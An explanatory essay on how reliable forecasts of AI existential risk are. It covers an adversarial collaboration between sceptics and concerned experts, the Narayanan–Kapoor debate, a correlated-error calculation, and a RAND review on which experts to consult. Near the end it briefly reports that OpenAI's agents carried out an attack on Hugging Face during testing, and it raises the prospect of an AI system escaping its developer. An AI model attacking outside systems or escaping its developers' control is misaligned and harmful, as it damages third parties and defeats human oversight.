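In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people looked for questions that would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and others who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

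The sceptics read material on the case for concern, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

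The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics at the start | Sceptics at the end | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
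| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the arguments may have contributed little to this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

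For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute chose sceptics whose estimates of the risk had stayed below 1% throughout the 2022 tournament, so months of argument had already failed to move them. One reader of the paper thought the failure to persuade these sceptics counted against the concerned side, because a long, complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. That point would be stronger if the institute had chosen the sceptics at random.

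Adversarial collaborations don't often end with one side adopting the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried one reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had been able to run studies that showed under what conditions each side was right, but nobody could run such a study on human extinction by 2100.

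The participants' four main remaining disagreements matched the four factors in a judgement of long-run risk: when AI would become far more capable than people at everything that matters (arrival), how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction (goals), how well society would respond (safeguards), and whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI (escalation). The dispute about escalation went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places, since the median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period were 1% and 32%.

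Over a longer period, the two sides were close. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would have at least one of several terrible effects in the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. These effects included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, which the figures of 20% and 0.12% don't show on their own.

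Some of the sceptics were also more worried than the label suggests. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that arguments with many steps could predict the future. For both groups, one of the most informative developments would be whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Following peers is reasonable if they have learned something, but it also makes opinions within each group tend to move together.

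### Should governments use these numbers?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that policymakers should not rely on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they point out that insurers can justify a price by counting accidents among similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom.

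Narayanan and Kapoor don't think forecasters' track records solve the problem of whose judgement should count. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But her Brier score on such a question would be worse by only about 0.0001, and most questions wouldn't involve such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster.

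That result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If she gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, she would start to look unreliable, because if her estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no disasters. So a record of questions about rare dangers can reveal overestimates of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has 300 questions that resemble extinction from AI.

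They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Their reasons are all plausible: people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, a high estimate can signal membership among safety researchers, and many forecasters have links to effective altruism. But they leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. That is a principle about who must defend a policy, and it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

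*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, objects that everybody who gives advice about AI already relies on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. They also come close to giving a number when they say that an American official's estimate of 15% is about a thousand times too high for her to call herself an optimist. That would put their limit for optimism at about 0.015%.

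Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, as an unintended error in the reply shows. In its example, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, but would raise this to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk alone comes to 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate. Readers could not have found this inconsistency if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried".

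The reply's best example of a useful forecast is less convincing. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. The warning was valuable, but forecasters could follow news of the crisis week by week, and they have a track record on questions of this kind.

Another reader, Aryeh Englander, accepted in a comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil that the forecasts are unreliable, but pointed out that this is also a reason to doubt that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether those policies would also work if the risk were high. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and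 warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence could do great harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Some decisions need more precise estimates than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values human survival at $1 million per person, or $8,000 trillion for 8 billion people.

- A monitoring programme that costs $8 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the risk is above 1 in 100,000.
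- A ban that costs $80 trillion and removes half of the risk is worth having only if the risk is above 2%.

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant, who put it at 20%, should both support the monitoring but disagree about the ban. A government can therefore start monitoring without deciding who is right, but to decide about the ban it needs some view of whether the risk is nearer to 0.12% or 20%. If it treated extinction as infinitely bad, any risk at all would justify any sacrifice, a danger Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

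### Why 1,580 answers may be worth ten

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging many estimates makes up for the weakness of each one, because the people who give them may share the same biases.

Suppose n people estimate something, and their errors are all of the same typical size. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the error in the group's average is:

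σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of k people with unrelated errors would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

AI Impacts' 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of judgements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

These values of ρ are illustrative. Nobody can measure the real value for extinction, because that would require knowing the right answer. But the jump in HLMI forecasts after ChatGPT appeared suggests that some correlation is likely. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1, even a million respondents would count as no more than ten independent ones.

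This doesn't weaken the survey as a measure of researchers' opinions, only as evidence that the opinions are right.

Surveying more researchers would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the survey to 3,160 researchers would leave the effective number at 2. Adding 20 people from another profession would nearly double it, to 3.9, if their errors were unrelated to the researchers' errors and the two groups' averages had equal weight. Each new person would also have to be about as accurate as each researcher, so recruiting people who know nothing about the subject would not help.

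### Who else should be in the room?

RAND, an American research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion in its 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. It finds that forecasts of advanced AI draw on a narrow range of methods and disciplines, and recommends including econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and people who study complex systems. It favours organised disagreement over consensus, so that governments can see whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

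RAND also finds that too few forecasts have come due to show which forecasters are reliable, that AI systems often master new benchmarks within two years, and that nobody independent has properly checked the most influential models of AI progress. RAND is encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But the people behind these methods know one another's work, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

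It recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do with wars they think unlikely, and deciding in advance what would make a government change its plans. One suggested trigger is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. It also recommends that forecasters estimate how different policies would change the outcome. An official who hears that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a monitoring programme would remove a tenth of the risk or none of it.

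RAND's review is mostly about when advanced AI will arrive, and it isn't a systematic survey of the research. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which is odd because RAND's researchers want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. The researchers say they checked every citation and found no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction.

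People who know the setting where an AI system is used can catch mistakes that its developers miss. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. A nurse might have noticed this sooner than a machine-learning researcher.

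Economists and historians can say how long a technology takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factories had to change their layout and organisation to benefit from it. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and they think its risks come mainly from its use, not its development. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not contain a system that escapes from its developer. Economists also have a poor record of predicting recessions, so it makes more sense to ask them how competition affects companies' behaviour on safeguards than when a disaster will happen.

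Superforecasters may be most useful for combining these judgements. They have practice in weighing conflicting evidence and keeping their probabilities consistent, and they can do this without being the best judges of any single factor. The table shows which groups seem best placed to inform each factor.

| Factor | Best placed to inform it | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Machine-learning researchers and forecasters who follow AI closely, with economists on investment and adoption | They can check short-term predictions and correct them | They have no good record beyond a few years |
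| Goals | Researchers who run alignment experiments, with outside machine-learning researchers to repeat them | They can see what training does to real systems | Many belong to a small, worried community, and future systems may behave differently |
| Safeguards | Security engineers on technical defences, and regulators and people who study accidents and organisations on companies' conduct | They have seen defences fail under attack and rules fail under pressure | They know less about AI, and companies control much of the evidence |
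| Escalation | Specialists in disease, weapons, infrastructure and disaster response | They know what makes mass killing difficult and how societies recover | They have never faced an opponent more capable than people |
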